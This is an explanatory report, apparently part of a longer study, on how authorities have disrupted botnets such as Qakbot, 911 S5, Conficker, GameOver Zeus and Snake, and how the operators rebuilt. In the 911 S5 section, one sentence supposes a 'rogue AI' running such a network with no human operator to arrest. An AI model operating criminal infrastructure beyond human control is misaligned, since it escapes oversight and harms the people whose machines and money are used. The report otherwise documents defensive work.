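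The FBI could check this list against the blockchain, the public record of bitcoin transactions. The list included a payment of 19.1543 bitcoin on December 20, 2022, for an attack on a Tennessee music company, and the blockchain showed the same amount arriving in one of the wallets that day. Investigators later estimated that more than 80% of the value they seized from these wallets came from ransom payments.

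The authorities seized or froze about $8.6 million in cryptocurrency, including over 170 bitcoin. They did this on August 25, the day the uninstaller went out, so the administrators had little chance to move the money after noticing they had lost the botnet.

### New samples and other methods

The Justice Department announced no arrests in August 2023, and new samples of Qakbot had appeared by the end of that year. The Register, a technology news site, reported in a headline that the takedown had kept the criminals away for "just 3 months". Another of its headlines reported a boom for DarkGate, a rival program, after Qakbot's fall, so some of Qakbot's customers may have switched suppliers.

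On May 22, 2025, US prosecutors unsealed an indictment against Rustam Gallyamov, a 48-year-old from Moscow. They accuse him of developing Qakbot from 2008 and leading the group behind it. He is presumed innocent, and the claims about his later activity are also allegations.

According to the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2025), the group also broke into companies without Qakbot, using what prosecutors call spam bomb attacks. Members researched a company and picked out employees in IT or administration. They flooded an employee's inbox by signing them up for large numbers of email subscriptions, then contacted the employee, posing as IT staff who could fix the problem. They tried to trick the employee into running malicious code or otherwise giving them access to the company's computers. The group then passed this access to ransomware gangs, as it had done with Qakbot infections.

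This method needs no botnet, so taking over relays or sending an uninstaller would not stop it. It probably takes more work per victim, since someone has to research each company and deceive an employee. The last Qakbot infection listed in the indictment was in February 2023, six months before the takedown. The lack of later ones fits the prosecutors' account that the group moved on to other methods and suggests that the new samples did not restore the old network, though the indictment gives only examples.

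The group could still make a lot of money. The indictment lists eight ransom payments that Gallyamov allegedly received. The largest in bitcoin was 19.8 bitcoin on January 17, 2025, after a Black Basta ransomware attack on a Pennsylvania technology company. A week later he allegedly received 9.4 bitcoin from a Maryland insurance company after a Cactus ransomware attack. If the allegations are true, he kept collecting ransoms after losing the botnet, though these examples can't show whether his total income fell after 2023.

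In April 2025, the FBI seized over 30 more bitcoin and about $700,000 in a cryptocurrency tied to the dollar. The two January payments totaled about 29 bitcoin, so the seizure may have included much of that money. By May 2025, everything the FBI had taken from Gallyamov was worth over $24 million, according to the US Department of Justice's *Leader of Qakbot Malware Conspiracy Indicted for Involvement in Global Ransomware Scheme*. Most of the increase since 2023 came from the rising price of bitcoin.

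### Operation Endgame

The Justice Department coordinated the Gallyamov case with Operation Endgame, the campaign that had targeted TrickBot and five other malware families in May 2024. Endgame focuses on services that give ransomware gangs access to networks, as Qakbot did. Police repeat the raids, add new targets and pursue the people as well as their servers.

In the week of the indictment, the authorities took down more than 300 servers and obtained international arrest warrants for 20 people, according to Eurojust's *Coordinated action to take down the most dangerous malware variants* (2025). They also put several suspects on the EU's Most Wanted list (Riehle, 2025, in the legal journal eucrim). Prosecutors unsealed the charges against Gallyamov on the same day as charges against 16 people over DanaBot, malware that had infected more than 300,000 devices (Reddick, in *DOJ charges man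 allegedly behind Qakbot malware*). But DanaBot had resurfaced by November, according to TechRadar's *Operation Endgame 3.0 push takes down more cybercrime servers, disrupting criminal gangs*.

Also in November 2025, police took down or disrupted over 1,025 servers belonging to three other operations: a password stealer called Rhadamanthys, a remote-control program called VenomRAT and a botnet called Elysium. They arrested VenomRAT's suspected main operator in Greece (Infosecurity Magazine's *Operation Endgame 3.0 Dismantles Three Major Malware Networks*).

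The June 2026 round began with SocGholish, which spread from hacked websites as a fake browser update. The authorities cleaned 14,971 of these sites, and the Dutch police fixed the weaknesses that had let the criminals in and notified the owners, according to The Brussels Times' *€41m crypto frozen in operation targeting ‘cybercrime-as-a-service’ networks*. The next targets were Amadey, which helps criminals get into computers, and StealC, which steals passwords. Police and companies acted against 326 servers and 142 domains and froze over €41 million in cryptocurrency.

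In the StealC case, as with Qakbot, the defenders used access to the criminals' systems. Researchers at the security companies Proofpoint and IBM X-Force found a weakness in the control panel that StealC's customers used, and the operation exploited it, according to Help Net Security's *Law enforcement hits StealC and Amadey malware networks* (2026). The researchers also wrote a program that imitated an infected computer to collect the malware the criminals were sending out.

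Microsoft said it had cut criminals off from more than 18,000 victims' computers. It had linked Amadey and StealC to over 140,000 infected computers in the first two weeks of May. If the two counts are comparable, that is roughly one in eight.

In November 2026, within five months of the June operation, police in nine countries acted against StealC again. They took down 102 of its servers, along with servers for a loader called Gootloader and a remote-control program called CastleRAT. They recovered over 6 million stolen logins, according to Help Net Security's *Operation Endgame malware takedown turns up over 6 million stolen logins* (2026). StealC's operators may have rebuilt after June, police may have missed part of the network the first time, or both.

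## 911 S5, 2024: seizing a proxy network's servers and arresting its operator

From 2014 to 2022, a service called 911 S5 rented out the internet addresses of other people's home computers. A customer's traffic went through a stranger's PC, known as a residential proxy, and seemed to come from that household. Most customers wanted only the address and had little use for the computer's processing power, whereas Qakbot's customers wanted a way into a company's network.

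### What the customers paid for

Banks and online shops look at where a connection comes from when deciding whether to trust it. Brett Leatherman of the FBI told reporters that logging in to accounts at US financial institutions is generally much easier from a US address, according to CyberScoop's *Chinese national arrested for operating proxy service linked to billions in cybercrime*. 911 S5's customers could pick an address by country, state, city, ZIP code or internet provider, according to the indictment in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Wang* (2023). Someone with a card stolen in Dallas could appear to be shopping from Dallas.

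The indictment gives the example of a ThinkPad belonging to a resident of Frisco, Texas. A free program called MaskVPN infected the laptop on March 16, 2021. In April, a customer who had paid 911 S5 in bitcoin that January went online through the laptop's IP address five times. In July 2022, 911 S5 charged $28 for the use of 150 IP addresses, or about 19 cents each, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2024).

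Prosecutors say 911 S5 took in about $99 million between 2018 and July 2022, but the losses from fraud were far larger. The US government traced about 560,000 fraudulent unemployment claims to the service's addresses and put the loss at more than $5.9 billion, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *911 S5 Botnet Dismantled and Its Administrator Arrested in Coordinated International Operation*. Other customers used the addresses to send bomb threats or exchange child abuse material.

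Investigators came across the service through a much smaller fraud. In December 2020, the Defense Criminal Investigative Service began investigating a suspect in Ghana who had used 911 S5 to order goods with stolen cards from the US military's online store. The fraudsters placed about 2,525 orders worth $5.5 million, but fraud checks and investigators stopped most of them, and the loss was about $254,000.

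### Free VPNs with a backdoor

Wang Yunhe, a Chinese national and citizen of St. Kitts and Nevis, is accused of creating 911 S5. Some victims deliberately installed its software as a free VPN (virtual private network), which hides where a user's traffic comes from. The VPNs largely worked as advertised, but they also installed a backdoor that let the service control the computer and restarted whenever the computer did.

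Other victims got the same software hidden in pirated games and programs. KrebsOnSecurity (2022) linked the service to a scheme that paid people for each installation, with higher rates for computers in Europe, Canada and the United States. The scheme let them choose how to spread the software.

Prosecutors say Wang hired a specialist in 2019 to disguise the software from antivirus programs, and pressured companies to put it on their lists of approved programs. Brian Krebs, replying to a reader of his investigation, wrote that the proxy software seemed to have always been classed as "potentially unwanted", a milder category than malware. He thought this was partly because companies often sue when someone calls their product malware.

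911 S5 said its network was made up of volunteers. It told Krebs that the terms of use explained how the software worked, and that customers could not reach other devices on a volunteer's local network. But researchers at the University of Sherbrooke in Canada found that the free VPNs tricked people into joining, and that a customer could open shared resources on the same network as the infected computer. Some of the computers for rent were inside universities, water utilities, defence contractors and police networks.

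### 19 million addresses and 150 servers

Prosecutors say the service collected more than 19 million unique IP addresses, including 613,841 in the United States. Krebs's report on the arrest described these as 19 million individual computers, but the Justice Department referred only to "millions" of computers associated with the addresses. The number of computers was probably far below 19 million, because Torpig's bots averaged almost seven addresses each in ten days and 911 S5 collected addresses over eight years.

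The service offered at least 200,000 addresses at any one time, about 1% of the 19 million total. In July 2022, the security company Spur counted nearly 200,000, including more than 42,000 in the United States, while the Sherbrooke researchers found about 120,000 in all. The United States had about a fifth of the addresses in Spur's count but only 3% of the 19 million. This may be because internet providers elsewhere change their customers' addresses more often, so each computer there would appear many more times in the total.

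Wang allegedly ran the network from about 150 servers, about 76 of which he leased from US companies. The servers sent commands to the infected computers and connected paying customers to those computers' IP addresses. The network was easier to seize than Emotet or Qakbot because a US court order could cover the servers leased from US companies.

### The shutdown of July 2022

911 S5 first went offline without any announced police action. Krebs published his investigation on July 18, 2022, naming Wang based on domain and company registrations. The service soon stopped taking new customers and payments, and on July 28 it said it was closing permanently. KrebsOnSecurity reported the next day that the service blamed a hacker, who it said had tampered with customers' balances in early July and later destroyed its data and backups.

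The only evidence for the hack is 911 S5's own statement. It may be true, but the service's alleged owner had just been publicly named and so had an obvious reason to shut it down. The FBI later said simply that the administrator had taken the service offline. US investigators had been on the case for about nineteen months when the service shut down, but Singapore's police began working with them only afterward, in August 2022, according to Asia News Network's *Chinese national arrested in S’pore for creating malware* (2024).

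Whatever the cause, the shutdown shows that a botnet can remain a threat if it loses its servers but nobody cleans the infected computers. A Texas grand jury indicted Wang under seal on May 10, 2023, a little over nine months after the shutdown. The indictment warned that the computers "remain actively compromised" and that someone could turn the botnet into a new proxy service "at any time".

The service returned as CloudRouter in October 2023, according to the FBI's *Guidance on the 911 S5 Residential Proxy Service* (2024). Prosecutors seem to have expected this, because their indictment already listed cloudrouter.io among the domains they wanted the court to take from Wang. The FBI did not say how many of CloudRouter's addresses came from computers infected before the shutdown. Some owners would have replaced their computers in the fifteen months between the shutdown and CloudRouter's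 launch, so the new service may also have needed to infect more computers.

### The arrest and the seizures

The United States asked Singapore to extradite Wang on February 14, 2024, according to the Singapore High Court's judgment in *Wang Yunhe v Attorney-General* (Chua, 2026). Police arrested him at his home on May 24, and that weekend the FBI seized CloudRouter's website. In all, the authorities seized 23 domains and over 70 servers, which the U.S. Department of Justice called the backbone of both 911 S5 and CloudRouter, the newer service. Officers also searched homes and seized assets worth about $30 million.

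On May 28, the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Wang, three companies he owned or controlled, and two associates, Jingping Liu and Yanni Zheng. According to the indictment, two people with the same initials as the associates helped him move money and pay for servers.

Seizing the servers alone would have left Wang free to lease new ones, and prosecutors say he had already tried to rebuild the service once, as CloudRouter. If police had only arrested him, his associates might have kept it running. Doing both worked because a few people rented the servers and collected the money, and one of them lived in a country that would arrest him. A rogue AI might have no human operator to arrest.

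### What stayed on the victims' computers

The authorities asked owners to remove the software themselves. The FBI named six programs to look for: MaskVPN, DewVPN, PaladinVPN, ProxyGate, ShieldVPN and ShineVPN. Owners could check the Windows Task Manager to see whether any was running. Some programs had their own uninstaller. For the others, the FBI told owners to use the Windows list of installed programs, according to Malwarebytes' *How to tell if a VPN app added your Windows device*.

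Finding this software was easier than finding Emotet, which hid under a random name. But people who had got the software with a pirated game had no reason to think they had a VPN. The FBI also advised companies to have employees check any personal computers they used for work. Neither the FBI's notice nor the Justice Department's announcement gave the number of computers cleaned.

Nine months earlier, the FBI had sent an uninstaller to Qakbot's victims. A similar step might have been possible here, because 911 S5's servers could also send programs and commands to infected computers. The authorities did not explain why they had not taken it. One reason may be that, unlike Qakbot, MaskVPN was a program some people had chosen to install and were using, without knowing what else it did. Deleting it would have taken away a VPN that some of them relied on.

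The Justice Department nevertheless announced that the government had "closed the existing malicious backdoors" by seizing the domains. This can mean that the infected computers lost contact with the servers through which customers had used them, but not that the backdoors were gone. The indictment defines a backdoor as a type of malware on the computer, and the FBI was telling owners on the same day how to remove it.

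A backdoor closed in this sense stays closed only while police hold every domain and server that could give it orders. HKCERT's *Massive "911 S5" Botnet Affecting Nearly 19 Million IP Addresses Worldwide*, an advisory from Hong Kong's computer emergency response team, warned that infected devices still posed a risk. CyberInsider's *Six VPN apps introduced botnet malware on systems since 2014* said that Wang's co-conspirators could order the computers to switch to new servers. To do that, they would need a remaining channel that the software accepted, and the Justice Department did not say whether one existed. But the network had already come back once after losing its servers.

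The department thanked Shadowserver, which runs sinkholes, for its help, but did not say whether the seized domains had been redirected to one. A sinkhole would have shown how many computers were still trying to connect, and therefore how well the appeal to owners had worked.

### The extradition case

Wang refused to consent to his extradition and has been in custody since his arrest. In February 2025 he asked a magistrate to rule that the police had unlawfully seized 12 of the 50 items they took from him, including phones, a laptop and storage drives. He also asked for the evidence behind the US request. The magistrate turned him down, and so did the High Court.

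Singapore's highest court dismissed Wang's last appeal over the seized items on July 9, 2026, according to *Cybercrime suspect fails in appeal to challenge police’s seizure of his belongings* (Lum, 2026). The court ruled that the magistrate had no power to hear the challenge. Wang should have gone to the High Court within three months of the seizure, but he waited almost nine.

In August 2026, more than two years after Wang's arrest, his extradition hearing had still not taken place. He has not been tried on the charges, which carry a maximum of 65 years in prison. He has been in custody throughout, so the delay matters more for him than for the botnet.

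### Whether other services took its place

Customers of proxy services had changed suppliers before. VIP72, 911 S5's largest competitor, closed in August 2021, and another rival, LuxSocks, closed in January 2022. Riley Kilmer, a co-founder of Spur, told Krebs that 911 S5's user base "skyrocketed" as a result.

When 911 S5 closed, users of crime forums could not find a service of the same size and quality. Kilmer expected the remaining competitors to gain customers at first and a new player to emerge eventually. She also thought the replacements would be easier to monitor and block. Closing the largest supplier probably made fraud harder for a while, which the earlier closures had not done. The new player that emerged was CloudRouter, which was at least partly 911 S5 under a new name.

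It is harder to tell whether the 2024 operation reduced the supply of hijacked home connections for longer. Criminals have kept finding devices to hijack. In June 2025 the FBI warned about BADBOX, a botnet of Android devices such as TV boxes. The EFF, a US digital rights group, noted in discussing the warning that such a device can come with a preinstalled app store that contains malicious code. Uninstalling one program may therefore not be enough to clean the device.

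In March 2026, the United States and its partners seized servers that controlled four botnets of household devices: Aisuru, KimWolf, JackSkid and Mossad. KimWolf alone had infected over a million devices, including digital photo frames and webcams, according to Alaska Native News' *Canadian man arrested by international authorities, charged with administrating KimWolf DDoS botnet* (2026). Its operators rented the devices to other criminals, as 911 S5's operator had done with PCs. But KimWolf's customers used the devices to flood websites and servers with traffic and knock them offline, so it was not a direct replacement for 911 S5.

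The KimWolf operation also took the steps in a different order. Police seized the servers first, US prosecutors charged the alleged operator on April 10, and Canadian police arrested him in Ottawa in May.

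## Conficker and GameOver Zeus: botnets with no single server to seize

Police cut 911 S5 off from the infected computers by seizing its servers and domains. Conficker, which appeared in November 2008, and GameOver Zeus, which followed in 2011, had no comparable set of servers to seize. Conficker's bots looked for orders at web addresses that changed every day, and GameOver Zeus passed its orders from one victim's computer to the next. Defenders cut off most of the bots in both networks from the criminals, but could not remove the malware remotely.

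### How Conficker spread

Conficker was a worm, malware that copies itself from one computer to another without anyone opening a file. It used a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had patched on October 23, 2008, about four weeks before the worm appeared. The security firm Qualys estimated that 30% of Windows computers still lacked the patch in January 2009, according to The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security based on interviews with 15 of the people who fought the worm.

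A second version, Conficker B, came out on December 29, 2008. It could also spread through USB sticks and shared folders with weak passwords, so a company that had cleaned its whole network could be reinfected by one employee's USB stick. It disabled antivirus programs and blocked visits to security companies' websites. One of the defenders later used this blocking as a test, with an "eye chart" web page that showed pictures from the blocked sites. Visitors who couldn't see the pictures probably had Conficker.

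Estimates of Conficker's size varied widely. The security company F-Secure put the peak at 15 million computers. Porras, Saïdi and Yegneswaran, in *A Foray into Conficker's Logic and Rendezvous Points*, thought the press figures were probably too high. By late January 2009 they had seen 4.7 million IP addresses with version A and 6.7 million with version B, but in early February fewer than 1 million were active for version A and fewer than 3 million for version B.

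### 250 domain names a day

Each bot running version A got the current date from a popular website, such as Google, and used it to compute 250 domain names ending in .com, .net, .org, .info or .biz. Like Torpig's bots, they all computed the same names, and they tried them every three hours, looking for a server with a new file. Version B computed a different list of 250 names, drawn from those five endings and three others, and tried it every two hours.

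The defenders had to register all of the day's domain names, because the operators needed only one. Researchers soon worked out how the names were calculated, but somebody had to pay to register them. *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010) describes how a small company, Support Intelligence, was registering 500 names a day at its own expense, presumably 250 for each version. Other companies began to contribute, but people at Neustar, which ran the .biz domain, considered the arrangement "fundamentally unsustainable".

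They could learn from a recent failure. In November 2008, the security company FireEye registered the domain names that Srizbi, a spam botnet, computed. After about two weeks, FireEye ran short of money and stopped, and Srizbi's operators regained control.

On February 3, 2009, staff from Microsoft, the FBI, security groups and the companies that ran the affected domain endings met in Atlanta with ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the internet's domain names. They agreed that these companies, called registries, would block Conficker's domain names themselves. ICANN waived its fees, and nobody had asked it to do so for such a reason before. China's registry agreed to block the .cn names.

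The coalition became known as the Conficker Working Group. By February 12, when Microsoft announced the group and offered a $250,000 reward for information leading to the worm's author, the group had registered every Conficker domain name for the next ten days. It pointed the names to sinkholes.

Some of the computed names already had owners. Conficker's bots were due to contact one of these, a Southwest Airlines domain, on March 13. That could have sent millions of computers to the airline's website at once, so Southwest redirected the domain to one of the group's sinkholes. The group investigated other names by hand. It occasionally shut down a legitimate website by mistake and restored it when the owner complained.

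### 50,000 domain names a day

Conficker's operators responded with version C, which began to spread in the first week of March 2009. It generated 50,000 domain names a day, with endings from 110 registries, most of them national. *Conficker C Analysis* (Porras et al., 2009) notes that this was apparently a direct reply to the Working Group. The operators could deliver the new version only to bots they could still reach, but the Working Group failed to block some domain names. The Rendon Group dates two of these mistakes to March 10 and 17 and blames them mainly on human error. Nearly a million computers received version C.

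The new list took effect on April 1, which left the group less than three weeks to recruit registries in more than 100 countries. ICANN had never tried to coordinate an emergency response with all of them. Some wanted a court order before blocking a name that somebody already owned, a few said the request would break national rules, and one accused ICANN of threatening it. The great majority cooperated, and the operators sent nothing through the new names on April 1.

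Piscitello nevertheless concluded that blocking names "does not scale" as a defence. The operators could make the list two hundred times longer by rewriting part of a program, while the defenders had to persuade about a hundred more organisations to do extra daily work. Each added organisation also increased the chance of a mistake. Most national registries promised to help only until the end of 2009, and some later said they would stop blocking version C's names.

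The longer list also made it harder for the operators to reach their bots. Each bot running version C tried only 500 of the 50,000 names, once a day. If the defenders had missed a single name, about 1% of those bots would have tried it that day. With the old lists, nearly every online bot running the matching version could have tried a missed name.

But the operators no longer depended on the domain names, because version C was also a peer-to-peer botnet. Its bots scanned the internet for each other, and when two met, they compared the version numbers of their files. The bot with the newer file sent it to the other. In April 2009 the operators used this channel to install a spam program and a fake antivirus product meant to frighten people into paying $50 to $100. The installer removed itself on May 3 and left version C in place.

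Porras and colleagues, in *Conficker C P2P Protocol and Implementation* (2009), noted that defenders had no equivalent of domain blocking to stop peers from passing files to each other. The defenders' success was therefore clearest against versions A and B, which most infected computers were running. As far as the researchers could tell, no computers running version A had been upgraded to C.

The fake antivirus campaign was the operators' last known use of the botnet. Public attention may have scared them off, or they may never have had a bigger plan. In 2011, police in several countries arrested people connected with the fake antivirus business, which had taken in $72 million.

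### Why signed updates ruled out an uninstaller

Once the Working Group controlled the domain names, computers running Conficker versions A and B contacted its servers to request a program to run. Police used similar requests to replace Emotet and to stop Qakbot. The Working Group couldn't do the same, because Conficker accepted only files that carried its creators' cryptographic signature.

To sign a file, Conficker's authors computed a hash of it, a short string of data that changes if anyone alters the file, and used their private key to turn the hash into a signature. Every copy of Conficker contained the matching public key and used it to check that the signature belonged to that file and was made with the private key. Conficker discarded any file that failed the check.

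The public key can check signatures but not make them, so even researchers who fully understood Conficker's code could not produce an uninstaller that it would accept. The key was 4,096 bits long, far too long for anyone to work out the private key from the public one. Conficker applied the same check to every update it received, including files from peers.

The researchers also looked for mistakes in how Conficker used cryptography. Version B used the MD6 hash algorithm, which MIT researchers had published only weeks earlier with an error in their code. Porras and colleagues found the same error in Conficker but established that nobody could use it to take control of the bots. Version C already contained MIT's correction.

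Defenders could send a file to the Emotet and Qakbot botnets because they had got into the operators' systems. Conficker's authors had not been publicly identified when the Rendon Group wrote its report, so defenders knew of no computer to search for the private key. The Working Group was also a volunteer organisation with no warrant. Police followed its mailing lists but did not formally take part.

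The signature check did help the defenders in one way, because it would also have stopped a rival criminal who registered a name they had missed from installing a program. Some members still worried that a skilled group or a government might manage to hijack Conficker with enough effort.

Without an uninstaller, the defenders had to rely on ordinary security software. Microsoft added Conficker to its free removal tool on January 11, 2009, but the tool reached computers through automatic updates, which many infected computers were not receiving. The group set up a clean-up team only after the struggle over version C, and later called the clean-up its biggest failure. Some members thought nobody could have cleaned every computer.

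### Six years of sinkhole records

*Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) used Conficker sinkhole logs from February 2009 to September 2014 to measure how quickly infected computers disappeared. Conficker suited this purpose because its operators were no longer sending new versions or fighting for control, so the decline came mostly from people cleaning or replacing their computers.

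The logs contained 223 million IP addresses for 2009 alone, many times more than any estimate of the number of infected computers. As with Torpig, address changes caused most of the difference, but their effect varied by country. In Germany, a home connection typically got a new address every 24 hours, while a Dutch customer could keep the same one for months. A weekly count would therefore have made Germany's problem look much worse than it was.

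The researchers instead averaged the number of unique addresses seen each hour. Each hourly count missed the infected computers that were off or not calling in. But they wanted to know how fast the number of infected computers fell, and hourly counts give the right rate of decline if each includes roughly the same share of those computers from year to year.

Sinkholes had also sometimes gone offline for hours, and once for several weeks, which looked like a sudden drop in infections. To correct for this, the researchers compared each weekly figure with the median of the surrounding two months and discarded the 10% that differed most. They left out India, where internet providers put many customers behind one address, and Malaysia, where the data had gaps lasting months. For the remaining 62 countries, they divided the counts by the number of broadband subscribers.

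They then fitted a curve to each country's figures. Up to the peak, the number of infections followed an S-shaped growth curve, fast at first and slower as the worm ran out of vulnerable computers. After the peak, it followed exponential decay:

infections at time t = H × e^(−γ(t − t_P))

Here H is the number of infections at the peak, t_P is the time of the peak, and γ is the rate of decline per week. A country with a larger γ got rid of Conficker faster. The curves explained at least 95% of the variation over time in every country.

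Conficker infection rates peaked around the last weeks of 2010, almost two years after the Working Group began blocking domain names. Blocking the names kept the operators' orders from reaching infected computers but did not stop those computers from infecting others. Peak rates ranged from 0.01% of broadband subscribers in some countries to over 1% in others.

The median γ was 0.009, so infections in a typical country fell by 37% a year. The rate was about 23% in the slowest countries and more than 50% in the fastest. At the median rate, a country would need about a year and a half to halve its infections and nearly ten years to get rid of 99% of them. Nearly a million computers were still infected after six years. Farsight Security, a company that collects data on domain names, reported that over 700,000 addresses were still regularly calling in almost seven years after the worm appeared.

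### Whether national clean-up campaigns helped

Several governments and industry groups had set up national centres that collected data from sinkholes and other sources, told internet providers which of their customers had infections, and helped those customers remove the malware. Germany's centre, which opened in 2010, offered free removal tools on its website and ran a call centre. Australia, Ireland, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands ran similar programmes.

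Asghari and colleagues found no sign that countries with such programmes got rid of Conficker faster; some of these countries were among the quicker ones and others among the slower. A test comparing the two groups' rates of decline gave a p-value of 0.54, meaning that if the programmes had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise by chance more than half the time.

The campaigns may still have helped. With only about six countries in one group, the test could easily have missed a modest effect, and the German centre's staff said that much of the country's response to Conficker had taken place before the centre opened. But the result does rule out the large, consistent improvement that supporters of the programmes might have hoped for.

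The campaigns did not focus on company or university networks, but the researchers found that most infections were elsewhere. In Germany, for example, 89% of the infected addresses in 2010 belonged to the networks of consumer internet providers. People involved in the German and Dutch programmes said they had passed on the Conficker data, but providers may not have acted on it, since the botnet could no longer receive orders and contacting customers costs money.

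Even providers that did contact customers had trouble. Two in North America told the researchers that some customers ignored repeated warnings and others caught the worm again soon after removing it. But both providers had relatively low infection peaks, so their efforts may have helped. Finland, where providers and the authorities had worked together on infections since 2005, also had consistently low rates. It's hard to tell how much the programme helped, because rich countries with little software piracy generally had low rates.

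Piracy and digital development together explained 78% of the differences between countries in the height of the peak, after the researchers adjusted for how many people used vulnerable versions of Windows. Countries with high piracy rates had peaks about 5.5 times as high as those with low rates and similar digital development. People with pirated copies often turned off automatic updates because they feared an update would disable Windows. The researchers therefore recommended turning security updates on by default and delivering them to unlicensed copies too.

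In many countries, Conficker also declined more slowly than the use of Windows XP and Vista, the versions it mainly infected. Owners of infected computers were apparently slower than others to upgrade or replace them. A campaign that waited for old computers to go out of use would therefore have waited longest for the infected ones.

### How GameOver Zeus worked

GameOver Zeus was built to steal bank logins, which its operators used to transfer victims' money abroad. It was based on Zeus, an older program whose source code leaked in May 2011, according to the Shadowserver Foundation. Earlier versions of Zeus relied on central servers, which security companies routinely found and blocked.

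GameOver Zeus was a peer-to-peer botnet whose bots, like Sality's, kept lists of one another. They used these contacts to get software updates, new settings and the addresses of more peers. The law firm Alston & Bird wrote in its account of the takedown that instructions could come from any infected computer.

The operators also chose some bots to act as relays, as Qakbot's operators did. Other bots sent stolen data to these relays, which forwarded it towards the operators' own servers.

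If a bot lost contact with its peers, it could fall back on computed domain names, as Conficker did. The operators could register one of the names and use it to give the bot a new list of peers. To cut off the operators, defenders had to both break up the peer network and block the names, because the operators could control the bots through either one.

### Attacking a botnet through its peer lists

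A year before the takedown, Rossow, Andriesse and colleagues compared the peer-to-peer botnets of the time in *SoK* (2013). They considered many far more resilient than botnets with central servers, but also described two kinds of attack that only peer-to-peer botnets face.

In enumeration, an outsider asks a bot for its peers, asks each of those peers for theirs, and continues until most of the reachable network is mapped. Rossow's *P2PWNED*, accepted at IEEE S&P 2013, tested how well different botnets prevented enumeration. In poisoning, defenders give the bots false peers, as CrowdStrike did with Sality in 2026.

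Whether poisoning works depends partly on how the bots find each other. A bot that learns of new peers only from its existing ones can be trapped, because every sinkhole on its list can send it the addresses of more sinkholes. Conficker C's bots could find peers by scanning the internet, so a bot that had lost its real peers could probably have found others later.

### Operation Tovar

Police and companies took over GameOver Zeus on Friday, May 30, 2014, in Operation Tovar. The FBI, Britain's National Crime Agency and Europol took part, along with private partners including Shadowserver and Dell SecureWorks. The U.S. Department of Justice announced the operation the following Monday in *U.S. Leads Multi-National Action Against “Gameover Zeus” Botnet and “Cryptolocker” Ransomware*.

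The defenders set up machines that the bots would accept as peers and used them to spread the addresses of sinkholes. As the sinkhole addresses replaced the real entries on a bot's list, the bot lost contact with other infected computers and with the relays for stolen data. Dell SecureWorks described both technical measures against the botnet's control system and the police seizure of some of its infrastructure.

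The defenders needed court orders to block the fallback names. CRN's *Zeus Gameover Botnet Disrupted In Crackdown Tied To CryptoLocker* reports that a federal judge in western Pennsylvania granted a temporary restraining order covering the botnet's infected computers and the servers that communicated with them. The court's orders let the defenders keep the operators from using the computed names while the peer lists were being replaced, so a bot that lost its peers and tried the fallback could not reach the criminals. This combined Sality's kind of takedown with Conficker's, but the defenders had to block far fewer names than the Conficker Working Group did.

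GameOver Zeus had infected an estimated 500,000 to one million computers, about a quarter of them in the United States, according to the law firm Hunton. The authorities acted at the same time against CryptoLocker, ransomware that had infected about 234,000 computers. FedScoop's *Justice Department targets global cybercrime botnet* put the combined losses at more than $100 million.

GameOver Zeus accepted only updates signed by its operators, so the defenders could isolate the bots but could not send them an uninstaller. Shadowserver collected the addresses of infected computers so that their owners could be warned. The sinkholes had to keep answering the bots, so Shadowserver described the takeover as still under way after the announcement.

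### The new version of July 2014

US prosecutors charged a Russian, Evgeniy Bogachev, with running GameOver Zeus, but they did not announce his arrest. In July 2014, about six weeks after the takeover, researchers found a new version of the malware in spam emails. Whoever made it had removed the peer-to-peer network and relied on computed domain names instead. They also had to rebuild the botnet by infecting computers again, because the new version gave them no way to reach the bots the defenders had isolated.

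Asghari and colleagues called the attempt to sinkhole GameOver Zeus more of a "tug of war" than a definitive takedown. This fairly describes the contest with the operators, who could keep releasing new versions, but the old infections were a separate problem. During six weeks at the end of 2014, the GameOver Zeus sinkhole still received connections from almost 1.9 million IP addresses. Because addresses change, we can't tell from this count how many of the original 500,000 to one million computers were still infected.

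About 284,000 of those addresses, or 15%, also appeared in Conficker's sinkhole. Some of this overlap may come from different computers sharing an address or using it at different times. The researchers reduced the second problem by comparing the two lists day by day, and found an overlap of 6%. That is still high, given how few broadband customers had either infection. Some owners were probably having bank logins stolen from computers that had been contacting the Conficker sinkholes for years.

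## Snake, the KV botnet and PlugX: removing state hackers' malware from machines in use

The signature checks in Conficker and GameOver Zeus kept defenders from sending infected computers an uninstaller. But between May 2023 and January 2025, the FBI was able to use built-in commands against three later pieces of malware: Snake, a Russian espionage program; the KV botnet, which Chinese hackers ran on small office routers; and a version of PlugX, a Chinese espionage program that spread by USB stick. The owners kept using their machines throughout, and most did not know the machines were infected.

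### Snake's relay network

According to FBI agent Taylor Forry's *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41* (2023), a unit of the FSB, Russia's security service, began writing Snake in late 2003 and started using it in 2004. Security researchers call the unit Turla. Its targets included the governments of NATO members and the personal computer of a US journalist who had reported on Russia.

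Turla infected few computers to lower the risk of discovery. The FBI knew of hundreds, in at least 50 countries. Most only relayed documents stolen elsewhere. Between 2015 and 2017, for example, the FBI watched Turla try to copy what appeared to be internal United Nations and NATO documents from a foreign ministry through an infected computer in the United States. The ministry's network staff would have seen a connection to an ordinary US address.

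Snake was a peer-to-peer network like Sality, but much harder for an outsider to join. Each infected computer typically had the addresses of four others, and at most ten. It also had its own secret code and ignored any message that did not contain it.

### Decoding the messages

Snake ran inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it could inspect incoming connections before other programs received them. If the first data to arrive contained the computer's code, Snake kept the connection. Otherwise it passed the data on to the intended program, such as a web server. Snake's messages did not stand out to a firewall, because they arrived where normal traffic did and mostly looked like web traffic.

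Snake encrypted its messages in two layers. The first protected each session between two computers, using a key derived partly from a secret that both already held. The second protected the operators' commands, so relays could pass a command along but only the destination computer could read it.

The FBI got past these defences by studying infected computers with their owners' consent. On each one, Snake kept a file with the computer's code, the shared secret, half of the key pair for commands and the addresses of other infected machines. The agents also found that the short label Turla had added to every web-style message changed predictably from one message to the next, so the FBI could recognise Snake from as few as two or three packets (the small blocks in which data crosses a network). Over several years it built tools to detect, decrypt and interpret this traffic.

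The FBI found some victims by following leads from others. In 2016, agents found an address in the file on one infected computer and traced it to an organisation with computers in San Jose, California. The organisation let the FBI monitor its machines, and in 2018 their traffic led to a second victim in Syracuse, New York, whose traffic led to a server in Oregon. Another organisation in California let the FBI scan its computers but not monitor them, one victim refused to cooperate at all, and another had gone out of business and thrown the computer away.

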